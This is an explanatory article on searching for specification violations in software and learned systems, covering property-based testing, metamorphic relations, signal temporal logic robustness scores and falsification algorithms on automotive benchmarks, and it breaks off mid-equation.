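# Testing learned systems against formal specifications: falsification and property-based testing

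## What does it mean to search for violations of a specification?

Falsification and property-based testing are two closely related ways of testing a computer system. In both, an engineer writes down precisely what the system must or must not do, and a program runs the system on many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Neither method is meant to prove that no such input exists. Engineers who build controlled machines such as cars and aircraft tend to call the search falsification, while programmers who test ordinary software call it property-based testing. Researchers now use both on neural networks and language models.

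Suppose a simulated car's speed must stay below 120 during the first 20 seconds of a drive. The input is how the driver uses the throttle and brake during that time. There are infinitely many possible pedal patterns, and the requirement should hold for all of them. A search picks one pattern, simulates the drive and checks the speed. If the speed reaches 120 at any point in the 20 seconds, the search has found a violation and can stop. Otherwise, it tries another pattern.

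A *specification* is a statement of what a system must or must not do, exact enough for a machine to check a run against it. A *property* is a single checkable requirement that should hold for every input in a stated set. For example, the speed limit should hold for every pedal pattern the simulator accepts. A *counterexample* is an input, or a sequence of inputs, on which the system violates the property. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data, such as a language model or a neural network that controls the throttle. Engineers can't check such a system's behaviour by reading its code, because no one wrote that behaviour line by line.

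### The oracle problem

Testing requires a way to decide whether each run was acceptable, which testers call the *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. For the car, the oracle is trivial because it only has to compare the highest speed in the first 20 seconds with 120.

Often there is no practical way to check whether an output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the answer is a path, but in a large network, checking that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original task. The oracle problem severely limits automatic testing, because a computer can generate far more test cases than a person can judge. The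 problem is worse for language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that one question may have many good answers, the model may answer differently each time, and human labellers may disagree about which answers are correct.

A formal specification makes testing easier by describing what all acceptable outputs have in common, so the tester does not need to know the right output for any particular input.

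### Scoring, searching and proving

The difference between these activities is easiest to see on something small, such as a function that sorts a list of numbers.

One way to test a sorting function is to score it on a fixed sample. A tester writes down fifty lists with their sorted versions and counts how many the function gets right. Most benchmarks for language models work this way, and the resulting percentage describes only the items tested. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), a paper on testing a Python library for irregular arrays, notes that fixed samples can miss edge cases and that a programmer can fit the code to them. The second weakness is a bigger worry for a learned system, because training fits the system to samples.

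The tester can instead search for a violation by stating the property a sorting program should satisfy (the output contains the same numbers as the input, each no greater than the next) and having a machine generate input lists. A single wrong output shows that the program violates the property. If a thousand outputs are correct, how strongly they suggest that the program satisfies the property depends on how the machine chose the lists.

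One could instead prove that the property holds for every list, including the ones nobody will ever run. The statement to prove is the same one the searcher tests. Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) used this in *FVSpec*. They collected 7,413 distinct property-based tests from public Python projects and had AI agents rewrite them as theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The rewriting worked for 2,623 of the tests, or 35%. Three AI models then tried samples of the resulting problems and solved on average 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. Even a finished proof applies to a Lean re-implementation, not the Python code that people run. In 41% of the problems, the agents did not manage a full re-implementation and left a stub.

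### Why proof is often out of reach

Those percentages will soon look low. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that proofs that once took experts months became much easier to get with the frontier models of late 2025. A wrong proof from a model does no harm because the checker rejects it. But the checker cannot reject a wrong specification, so the work of stating the right property remains.

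Large learned systems are hard to verify for a different reason. A proof about an ordinary sorting function can follow the reasoning its author used to structure it. A trained network is a long series of multiplications and additions involving millions or billions of numbers, and nobody chose those numbers by reasoning that a proof could follow. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judged that verifiers could handle small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large. (A cyber-physical system is software that controls a physical process, such as a car or a pacemaker.) Verifiers have improved since, but the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP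 2026)* still ranks them on how well they scale and how fast they run.

The gap is wide for language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one behaviour, closing an opened quotation mark, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The solver checked a component built for the purpose, not the model's own mechanism, and the guarantee covers a declared set of prompts. The paper reports a counterexample from outside that set.

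The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, there are *V*<sup>*n*</sup> prompts of length *n*. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier that can only run the model on prompts and read its outputs must, in the worst case, test every prompt in the set it is checking. A verifier that can inspect the model's internals avoids this bound, but it needs a set of prompts with enough structure to reason about as a whole, such as all strings that fit a given pattern.

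Proving anything about the car's speed requires equations for the engine, the gearbox and the road as well as the controller. Engineers often have a simulator they can run but no equations that a prover could use.

### Why a counterexample needs no proof

A counterexample can be checked without relying on the search that found it. If a search finds a pedal pattern that takes the car to 121 when the limit is 120, anyone with the simulator can replay the pattern and confirm the violation. They do not have to understand the controller, trust the search algorithm or know how many patterns the search tried first. The replay shows that the simulated car violates the property as written. It does not show whether a real car would do the same, or whether 120 was the right limit.

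Corso and colleagues distinguish a *safety property*, which rules out a bad event, from a *liveness property*, which requires that a good event eventually happen. One recorded run can refute a safety property, but it cannot refute a liveness property such as "the car eventually reaches its goal", because the car might arrive just after the recording ends. Refuting that requires an argument about all later time. In practice, engineers add a deadline. One example in the survey requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal within the next 100 seconds, which a 100-second recording is enough to check.

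### The property-based testing loop

*Property-Based Testing in Practice*, by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, describes properties as executable specifications, which are small programs that take an input, run the code under test and return true or false. The tester also needs a *generator* to produce inputs, a search that feeds them to the property, and a way of *shrinking* inputs that fail. Testing a sorting function illustrates how each part works and how it can go wrong.

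The tester first chooses a property that the program must satisfy. If a trusted sorting function already exists, the property can be that the new one always agrees with it. The tutorial for Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python, does this with Python's built-in sort. Without a trusted version, the tester has to state what sorting means, and it is surprisingly easy to leave out a requirement. The example on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation checks that the output is in ascending order and has the same *set* of elements as the input. Because sets ignore repetition, a faulty function that sorts correctly but drops duplicates, turning [0, 0] into [0], would always pass that test.

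To test a sorting function, the generator can simply make lists of random integers, but generating good tests is harder when only some inputs are valid. In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. Their tool generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order, and the function passed all 100 tests. Short lists are in order by chance far more often than long ones, so 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had a single element. Only 19 tests inserted a number into a list of two or more elements. They note that it is easy to write an incorrect insertion function that works on lists of at most one element. A generator that builds ordered lists directly solved the problem. Developers at the trading firm Jane Street told Goldstein and colleagues in interviews that they still struggled to produce inputs that they were convinced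 exercised the property well.

The simplest way to search is to test many random inputs. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both try 100 by default, which can be more than enough. Claessen and Hughes deliberately misstated a law about reversing lists, claiming that reversing two joined lists is the same as reversing each list and joining the results in the same order. The first test refuted it, with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. But 100 random inputs may have almost no chance of triggering a rare failure, so falsification tools for cars and aircraft usually use the results of earlier runs to choose the next input.

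A test can fail even when the code is correct. When the Hypothesis tutorial widens its generator from integers to decimal numbers, a sorting function that had passed now fails on [1.0, nan, 0]. The value nan ("not a number") represents an undefined result and cannot be ordered relative to other numbers. The tutorial responds by excluding nan from the generated inputs. The counterexample was genuine, but it showed that the tester had not decided which inputs the property should cover.

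The last step is shrinking. Random inputs that fail tend to be long and cluttered, which makes it hard to tell which values matter. The tool therefore tries simpler versions of the failing input, keeping any that still fails, until it can find no simpler one. For the sort that drops duplicates, tested against a property that catches the fault, the Hypothesis project's introductory page gives the final result as [0, 0], a list containing only a duplicated value.

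MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain how Hypothesis shrinks failing inputs of any kind. A generator makes each input through a series of random choices, in effect coin flips, and Hypothesis records them. To shrink the input, it shortens or simplifies the record and runs the generator again from the new record. In their worked example, a program crashes on lopsided tree diagrams. The first failing tree came from 25 coin flips, and shrinking reduced this to 7, which produce the smallest possible lopsided tree. Because every shrunk input comes from the generator, it meets the conditions the generator was built to respect. In general, the method finds a failing input that no small change can simplify further, though a simpler one may exist.

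### Metamorphic relations

Testers can sometimes state how two outputs should compare even when they can't state what a correct output looks like. A property of this kind is called a *metamorphic relation*. Terragni writes its general form as *R<sub>i</sub>* ⇒ *R<sub>o</sub>*, which means that if two inputs are related by *R<sub>i</sub>*, their outputs must be related by *R<sub>o</sub>*. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and compares the outputs. For example, changing the sign of the input to a function that squares numbers should not change the output, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct square.

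The shortest-path program is a more useful example. If every road runs both ways, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. Chen and colleagues planted an error in such a program by making one line overwrite a stored distance without checking whether the new one was shorter. The program then returned a plausible distance of 34 from *c* to *a* in a small network. Asking for the distance from *a* to *c*, and for the two legs of the route separately, revealed the error.

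One relation can check any number of generated pairs, so it is an oracle that takes little effort. It is only a partial oracle, because a program that answered 0 to every question would satisfy the return-journey rule.

### Origins

In 1969, Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference on software engineering that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Much of the field's later work has aimed to find bugs. An early example was DAISTS, a 1981 system that turned equations about a data type into test code, though users still had to supply the test inputs by hand.

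Metamorphic testing began with a 1998 technical report, in which Chen and colleagues argued that testers waste the tests that pass. They proposed using each passing test, together with its output, to construct further tests aimed at errors the first had missed. QuickCheck followed two years later as a tool for the programming language Haskell, with about 300 lines of code. Claessen and Hughes described it as a combination of "two relatively old ideas", specifications as oracles and random testing. The first version had no shrinking. They credit that feature to a user, Andy Gill, who got tired of enormous counterexamples and adapted the tool to look for smaller ones.

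The Hypothesis library brought property-based testing to Python. Its code repository dates from March 2013, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. In April 2026 the Hypothesis developers released a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories, so the practice has spread well beyond the Haskell programmers who started it.

Control engineers reached the same idea in a different way. Their systems produce curves of speed, height or pressure over time, and they needed a language for requirements on such curves. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL), in which the speed requirement becomes the short formula "always, between 0 and 20 seconds, speed is below 120". Later in the decade Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas worked out how to measure how far a curve is from violating or satisfying such a formula. A search could then use that number to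 tell whether a curve passed narrowly or comfortably.

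## How does a temporal-logic requirement become a number to minimise?

Signal temporal logic (STL) has rules for deciding whether a recorded run satisfies a formula, and also rules for measuring by how much the run satisfies or violates it. This measure, the *robustness value*, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. To find a violation, a search minimises the robustness value, trying to get it below zero.

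### Scoring a formula

The smallest useful STL formula is an *atom*, an inequality about the signals at one moment. It has the form *h* ≥ 0, where *h* is a function of the signals, so "speed at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a standard grammar for building larger formulas:

*φ* ::= true | *h* ≥ 0 | ¬*φ* | *φ*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *φ*<sub>2</sub> | *φ*<sub>1</sub> U<sub>[*a*, *b*]</sub> *φ*<sub>2</sub>

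A formula is the constant "true", an atom, "not *φ*", "*φ*<sub>1</sub> and *φ*<sub>2</sub>", or "*φ*<sub>1</sub> until *φ*<sub>2</sub>", where *φ*<sub>2</sub> must be true at some point between *a* and *b* seconds from now. The other operators are abbreviations. "*φ*<sub>1</sub> or *φ*<sub>2</sub>" means that they are not both false, and "if *φ*<sub>1</sub> then *φ*<sub>2</sub>" means "not *φ*<sub>1</sub>, or *φ*<sub>2</sub>". "Eventually *φ*" (F) means "true until *φ*", and "always *φ*" (G) means "not eventually not *φ*".

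*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gave the scoring rules for a closely related logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated them for STL. Below, *ρ*(*φ*, *t*) is the score of *φ* at time *t* in one run, and the score of the whole run is *ρ*(*φ*, 0). The constant "true" has a score of infinity.

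- *ρ*(*h* ≥ 0, *t*) = *h*(*t*). An atom scores its margin at that moment. At a speed of 90, "speed at most 120" scores 30.
- *ρ*(¬*φ*, *t*) = −*ρ*(*φ*, *t*). "Not" flips the sign, so at the same speed "speed above 120" scores −30.
- *ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*) = min(*ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub>, *t*), *ρ*(*φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*)). "And" scores as low as its weaker half.
- *ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*) = max(*ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub>, *t*), *ρ*(*φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*)). "Or" scores as high as its stronger half.
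- *ρ*(G<sub>[*a*, *b*]</sub> *φ*, *t*) = the minimum of *ρ*(*φ*, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*. The worst moment in the window sets the score of "always".
- *ρ*(F<sub>[*a*, *b*]</sub> *φ*, *t*) = the maximum of *ρ*(*φ*, *t*′) over the same window. The best moment sets the score of "eventually".
- *ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub> U<sub>[*a*, *b*]</sub> *φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*) = the maximum, over *t*′ in that window, of min(*ρ*(*φ*<sub>2</sub>, *t*′), the minimum of *ρ*(*φ*<sub>1</sub>, *t*″) for *t*″ from *t* to *t*′). To score "until", choose a moment *t*′ for *φ*<sub>2</sub> to come true. Take the margin of *φ*<sub>2</sub> at that moment and the worst margin of *φ*<sub>1</sub> up to it, and keep the lower of the two. The best choice of *t*′ gives the score.

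*Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2019) applies the "eventually" rule to a simulated car whose engine must reach 2,000 revolutions per minute within 20 seconds. In three runs, the engine peaked at about 3,718, 3,264 and 1,896 within the time limit. Subtracting 2,000 from each peak gives scores of about 1,718, 1,264 and −104. The third run is a counterexample because its score is negative.

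Longer formulas work the same way, starting from their innermost parts. The calculation adds little to the time a simulation takes. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the recorded signal.

### Ten numbers for two pedals

The speed limit of 120 is requirement AT1 of a standard test case, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how a yearly competition between falsification tools uses this test case. The simulator takes the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) as inputs and returns the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear (1 to 4).

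AT1 is the formula G<sub>[0, 20]</sub> (speed ≤ 120). The rule for "always" sets the score to the minimum of 120 − speed over the first 20 seconds, or 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues simulate two drives from a standing start. In one, the driver holds full throttle for about 17 seconds, then begins to ease off. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, for a score of about +0.4, and passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the limit no longer applies. In the other, the driver never eases off. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the score is about −0.2, so this drive is a counterexample.

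Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues follow an existing tool and describe the pedal inputs for a 50-second drive with ten numbers. Setting both pedals every hundredth of a second would take about 10,000, far too many to search well. Seven of the ten numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced times, about 8.3 seconds apart, and three set the brake at the start, middle and end. The program draws a smooth curve through each set of points and feeds the curves to the simulator. The easing-off drive is (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the counterexample has 100 in all seven throttle places and 0 in the three brake places.

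Every candidate drive is now a point in a ten-dimensional box, [0, 100]<sup>7</sup> × [0, 325]<sup>3</sup>, and each point has a score. Falsification minimises the score over the box, using any optimiser that needs only simulated runs. This is easier than ordinary minimisation in one respect, because the search can stop at the first negative score.

The box leaves out most of what a driver could do. The curve between two neighbouring throttle points only rises or only falls, so the box can't represent a two-second stab at the pedal. If the only violations involve quick stabs, the search can't find them however long it runs. According to Lidén Eddeland, each extra number makes the space harder to search, but with too few the search can miss reasonable tests that would have violated the requirement. The competition has one track in which teams choose their own encoding and another in which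 the pedals hold constant levels and may jump at most every five seconds. Two tools that report on "AT1" may therefore have searched different sets of drives. The box also allows full throttle and full brake at once, which few people would attempt.

### What the sign and the size mean

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A score of zero does not settle whether the run satisfies the formula. In the competition report, AT1 is "speed below 120", while Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write "speed at most 120". The score is 120 minus the peak speed for both versions, so a drive that peaks at exactly 120 scores zero, although it violates the first version and satisfies the second.

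They also proved that if a run scores +0.4, any other run whose signals stay less than 0.4 away from it at every moment satisfies the formula too. This is useful when a simulator is slightly inaccurate. If an engineer knows that the real car's speed never differs from the simulated speed by more than 0.3, a simulated score of +0.4 on a speed requirement means that the real car also meets the requirement on that drive.

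The score is only a lower bound on the distance to a violation. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0, with the requirement that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow anything between −2 and 2, so the signal is 2 away from a violation. But it is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, and "or" takes the larger of these two distances, so the score is 1. In another of their examples, a requirement that no signal can violate scores 0. The score equals the true distance when a satisfied formula uses only "and" and "always", so the +0.4 for the speed limit is exact.

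Even when it is exact, the margin only measures the distance between speed curves. It doesn't measure how much the pedal inputs would have to change to cause a violation, since a slight change might shift the speed by a lot or not at all. It also doesn't measure how likely or harmful a violation would be. Scores for different requirements aren't comparable either, so a margin of 1,718 revolutions per minute isn't necessarily safer than one of 0.4 units of speed. This causes trouble when a single requirement involves both engine speed and vehicle speed.

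### Quantities on different scales

Under requirement AT6a of the transmission benchmark, a car whose engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. By the rules above, its score is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed over the 30 seconds minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first 4 seconds. The requirement is violated when both numbers are negative, which happens when the car exceeds 35 within 4 seconds and the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for all 30.

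Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 in two drives, and the car reaches 25 in the first and 40 in the second during the opening 4 seconds. The car in the second drive is already fast enough for a violation. But both drives score 1,500, since max(1,500, 10) and max(1,500, −5) are equal. The engine term masks the speed term. An optimiser that follows this score will first lower the revs, and the simplest way to do that is to use less throttle, which makes the car slower.

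Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. It depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If the simulator counted revolutions per hour, the 1,500 would become 90,000 for the same drive. The problem is common because most industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, the system must respond like that", which always puts two terms under a maximum. Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition does not help, and they doubt that any fixed replacement would.

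Their remedy is to work on one half at a time instead of comparing the two. The search decides which half to work on next with a method designed for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The "payout" here is how far a half's score has fallen relative to its own earlier values, so the units cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the search.

A later tool, ForeSee, extends the idea to formulas with many nested parts. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe it, ForeSee scores a chosen chain of sub-formulas numerically and treats the rest as true or false. For AT6a, it might choose the engine half. The drive that reached only 25 then scores infinity, because the speed half is true and the requirement holds whatever the engine does. The drive that reached 40 scores 1,500, and the same quick start with lower revs would score less, so the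 optimiser has a direction to follow. The sign of this mixed measure still gives the correct verdict. However, ForeSee has to use some simulations to find out which part is worth scoring, and these may not help if every part is hard to violate.

### Signals that move in steps

Requirements AT51 to AT54 concern the gearbox. Whenever the car shifts into first gear, AT51 requires it to stay there for at least 2.5 seconds, and AT54 requires the same for fourth gear. Because the gear can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the score has only a few possible values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that it gets stuck at levels such as 0.5. A drive that holds fourth gear for 2.6 seconds can have the same score as one that holds it for 20, although the first was a tenth of a second from a violation. Most small changes to the pedal inputs don't change the score, so an optimiser can't use it to determine which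 changes bring the car closer to a violation.

Their own search, in which a language model proposes each new drive, found no violation of AT51 or AT54 in ten attempts at each, with up to 100 simulations per attempt. It found violations of the equivalent rules for second and third gear after an average of 1.3 and 2.3 simulations. Those rules have the same plateaus, but their violations are common enough that even random sampling finds them quickly. A flat score hinders a search most when violations are rare, because that is when the search most needs guidance.

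An engineer can also improve the score by hand. The tool ATheNA combines the robustness value with a measure that an engineer designs for each requirement. According to Khandait and colleagues, its team gave the robustness value a weight of 0.4 for the speed limit and zero for AT51 and AT54. For AT51, the handmade measure rewards heavy braking and throttle settings near 35, 0 and 50 at the first three points. The team found such input patterns by reverse-engineering the model, so the method depends on someone already having a good idea of where the fault lies.

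Another option is to measure the margin in seconds. Donzé and Maler define *time robustness* as how far the events in a run could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. If we apply it to the part of AT54 about holding the gear, the 2.6-second hold has a margin of 0.1 seconds and the 20-second hold has a margin of 17.5 seconds. Lidén Eddeland also met this difficulty in Volvo's models, where signals that switch between fixed values are common, and tried several other ways of scoring them. The thesis concludes that no scoring rule is best in general, because performance depends on both the requirement and the system.

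### One moment decides the score

Taking the minimum or maximum also discards most of a run. The score for the speed limit depends only on the highest speed in the 20 seconds. If one driver reaches 110 early and then coasts, while another is still accelerating hard through 110 as the window closes, both drives score 10. The second drive might break the limit if the driver pressed the pedal sooner, but the score doesn't reflect that.

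Donzé and Maler illustrate the same problem for "eventually" with three curves that must rise above zero within a time window. One stays positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one rises just before the deadline. All three get the same score because they have the same peak, even though the last would violate the requirement if it were shifted slightly later. The moment that determines the score can also jump from one part of a run to another as the inputs change. This puts sharp corners in the score, and gradient-based methods work poorly as a result.

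Some researchers replace the minimum and maximum with smoother operations. A common substitute for the minimum of the margins *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is −(1/*k*) ln(*e*<sup>−*kr*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>−*kr*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>). Every moment contributes to this score, with the worst ones counting most, and a larger *k* brings the result closer to the true minimum. However, the smooth score can have the wrong sign. If a signal stays 0.4 inside its limit at all 2,001 samples of a 20-second run, the formula with *k* = 10 gives about −0.36, falsely indicating a violation. A tool that searches with this score must therefore check each apparent counterexample against the original formula. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) mentions another alternative that builds the score from arithmetic and geometric means.

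Averaging over time can also give a higher score when a requirement is met sooner. Eberhart and Sprunger's lecture slides, *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, present a logic called AvSTL, in which the averaged form of "eventually" takes the mean score over all deadlines up to the real one. Suppose a signal must become positive within 10 seconds, and it jumps from below zero to 5 and stays there. Ordinary robustness is 5 no matter when the signal jumps within that time. The averaged score is 4 if it jumps after 2 seconds and 0.5 if it jumps after 9, so a search can use the score to tell which jump is closer to missing the deadline.

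A search can also keep the original score and use the moment that determined it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compute this moment, the *critical time*, by working through the formula and following whichever part supplied each minimum or maximum. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. They gave the critical time to the language model along with the score. In a test with a small model, this cut the average number of simulations needed to violate AT6a from 15.3 to 9.7, but on an aircraft benchmark the average rose from 1.9 to 3.2. They note that the idea would need rethinking for smoothed scores, which no single moment determines.

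The tool CRLFal gives feedback before the drive is over. Khandait and colleagues explain that it estimates from each partial run how much the car's current behaviour is contributing to a violation. A neural network chooses the pedal inputs and receives that estimate as a reward after each step, so it can learn from a promising start even if the full drive stays within the limit.

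## Which search algorithms find violating inputs, and how do they work?

Falsification tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Almost all of them otherwise use the same loop. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) describes it for a tool called Breach. An optimiser proposes a list of numbers, such as the ten that describe a drive. A generator turns them into pedal signals, the simulator runs the drive, and a monitor computes the robustness value. If that value is not negative, the optimiser uses it to propose another drive. Simulation is usually the slowest step, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need.

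This loop stops at the first violation, however unlikely the drive that caused it. To favour plausible failures, Corso and colleagues describe subtracting *λp*(**x**) from the score, where *p*(**x**) is how likely the input **x** is in real use and *λ* sets how much that likelihood counts. This method requires an estimate of how people drive, but the transmission benchmark gives only the range of each pedal.

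The search also depends on its starting input. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) starts from "corners-random" inputs, in which each number is set at random to the minimum or maximum of its range. The car breaks the speed limit of 120 if the first four throttle points are at 100 and the first two brake points are at 0, because those six numbers determine the inputs for the first 20 seconds. A random corner has a 1 in 64 chance of setting all six this way, whereas uniform random sampling almost never draws six near-extreme values together. Corners are poor starting points for AT6a, though, because violating it requires a moderate throttle, so that the car gains speed quickly while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute.

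No search algorithm is best on every system. The 2021 study *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* compared four algorithms on learned controllers and found that each one failed to falsify a system that another could. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner of the 2026 competition.

### Searching with the score alone

ATheNA, the tool that mixes an engineer's handmade measure into the score, uses *simulated annealing*. The search makes a small random change to the current drive and simulates the result. If the new drive scores lower, the search moves to it. If the new drive scores higher by Δ, the search still moves to it with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At *T* = 5, the search accepts a drive that scores 2 higher about 67% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, it does so about 2% of the time. Early on, the search can therefore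 escape a region where every small change raises the score. Annealing needs only a score from the simulator, and it still works when the score has sharp corners. But it makes little use of earlier results, so it suits fast simulators.

*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples a batch of drives from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess. It ranks them by score, then moves the centre towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions where they lie. If the low-scoring drives combine more throttle with less brake, the distribution stretches along that diagonal. CMA-ES therefore suits problems where several inputs have to change together. On a plateau, such as those of the gearbox requirements, the drives get equal scores, so the ranking can't guide the search.

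ForeSee runs CMA-ES inside a *Monte Carlo tree search* over the formula. It scores one chain of sub-formulas at a time, so that a large quantity can't mask a small one, and the tree search decides which chain to try. For AT6a, the first choice is between the engine half and the speed half. ForeSee runs CMA-ES on the chosen half for ten generations, records the result, and chooses again. The priority of each branch is its average result so far plus a bonus proportional to √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of tries and *n* is the number on that branch. The bonus brings the search back to a branch that did badly once. The tree search helps when a requirement combines signals on different scales. The speed limit has a single atom, so ForeSee has no branches to choose between and is equivalent to plain CMA-ES.

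*Bayesian optimisation* keeps every result and fits a statistical model to them. For any untried drive, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. Suppose it predicts 8, give or take 1, for one drive and 15, give or take 10, for another. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction, which gives 6 and −5, and simulates the drive with the lower result, here the second. Its predicted score is higher, but its actual score is more likely to be negative. Choosing drives this carefully is worthwhile when each simulation is slow and a few numbers describe the input. Kötz and colleagues point out that the method works poorly when the input takes many numbers to describe. It also models only how inputs map to scores, not how the system moves.

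ConBO-LS searches for violations of all ten transmission requirements together, since one simulated drive can be scored against all of them without further simulations. It joins the requirements with "and", and uses a drive's score on one requirement to help predict scores on the others. According to Khandait and colleagues, it samples 100 drives, then picks further drives one by one. Whenever a drive violates a requirement, ConBO-LS drops that requirement and continues with the rest. It had 1,500 simulations for all ten requirements together, while other tools could use up to 1,500 for each, so their counts are hard to compare. With only one requirement, ConBO-LS is ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

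### Searching a cheap substitute

Some industrial simulators take hours per run, and even at one hour each, 1,500 simulations would take two months. A tool can instead learn a fast approximation of the system, usually called a *surrogate*, search that for violations, and run only the promising inputs on the real simulator. A violation that appears only in the surrogate is *spurious*, and the tool uses it to improve the surrogate.

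ARIsTEO is the simplest example. In the competition it ran the real model once, then fitted a linear rule that predicts each output from two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs. It used an ordinary optimiser to find inputs for which the rule predicted a violation, tested each one on the real model, and refitted the rule whenever the real model did not produce the violation. Such a simple rule is quick to search, but may need many corrections if the real system is far from linear.

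Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, describes the two kinds of surrogate that FlexiFal offers. The first, NNFal, trains a neural network to imitate the system, then attacks that network with algorithms designed to make neural networks fail. When a counterexample proves spurious, NNFal adds a constraint that rules it out and searches again. The network must be trained in advance, as *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains, so the method's total computation includes the simulations that produce the training data.

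The second, DTFal, fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the inputs. Each leaf corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "early throttle above 85 and brake below 20". DTFal finds a leaf with a negative prediction, or the lowest prediction if none is negative, and generates new drives that meet its conditions. If none violates the requirement, it retrains the tree on more data. Engineers can read the conditions to help them find the fault. The size of FlexiFal's initial dataset was chosen by trial and error for each benchmark, and this would have to be repeated for a new system.

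FReaK fits a *Koopman model*, which computes up to 20 extra quantities from the recorded signals and uses a linear rule to predict them all at the next time step. Behaviour that is nonlinear in the original signals can be nearly linear in these quantities. Because the rule is linear, FReaK can compute every state the model could reach, and a solver can find the drive with the lowest score under the model. FReaK then simulates that drive on the real system and, if the requirement holds, retrains the model on the result. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, report that FReaK needed fewer simulations than every tool in the 2022 competition on 16 of 19 benchmarks.

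Most of the computation in FReaK happens in the solver. It must choose which half of an "or", or which moment of an "eventually", supplies the score, and each choice becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, so FReaK makes most sense when a simulation takes longer than solving a hard optimisation problem. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this solving time as the bottleneck and proposes a faster approach. Kötz and colleagues add that a finite set of extra quantities generally can't capture nonlinear behaviour exactly, and that the linear fit can be poor for systems that can settle in several different states.

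Their own tool, FalConN, learns nonlinear equations and applies *optimal control*, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, where the goal is a violation. It models the system as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *u*, *t*) + *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*, *u*, *t*),

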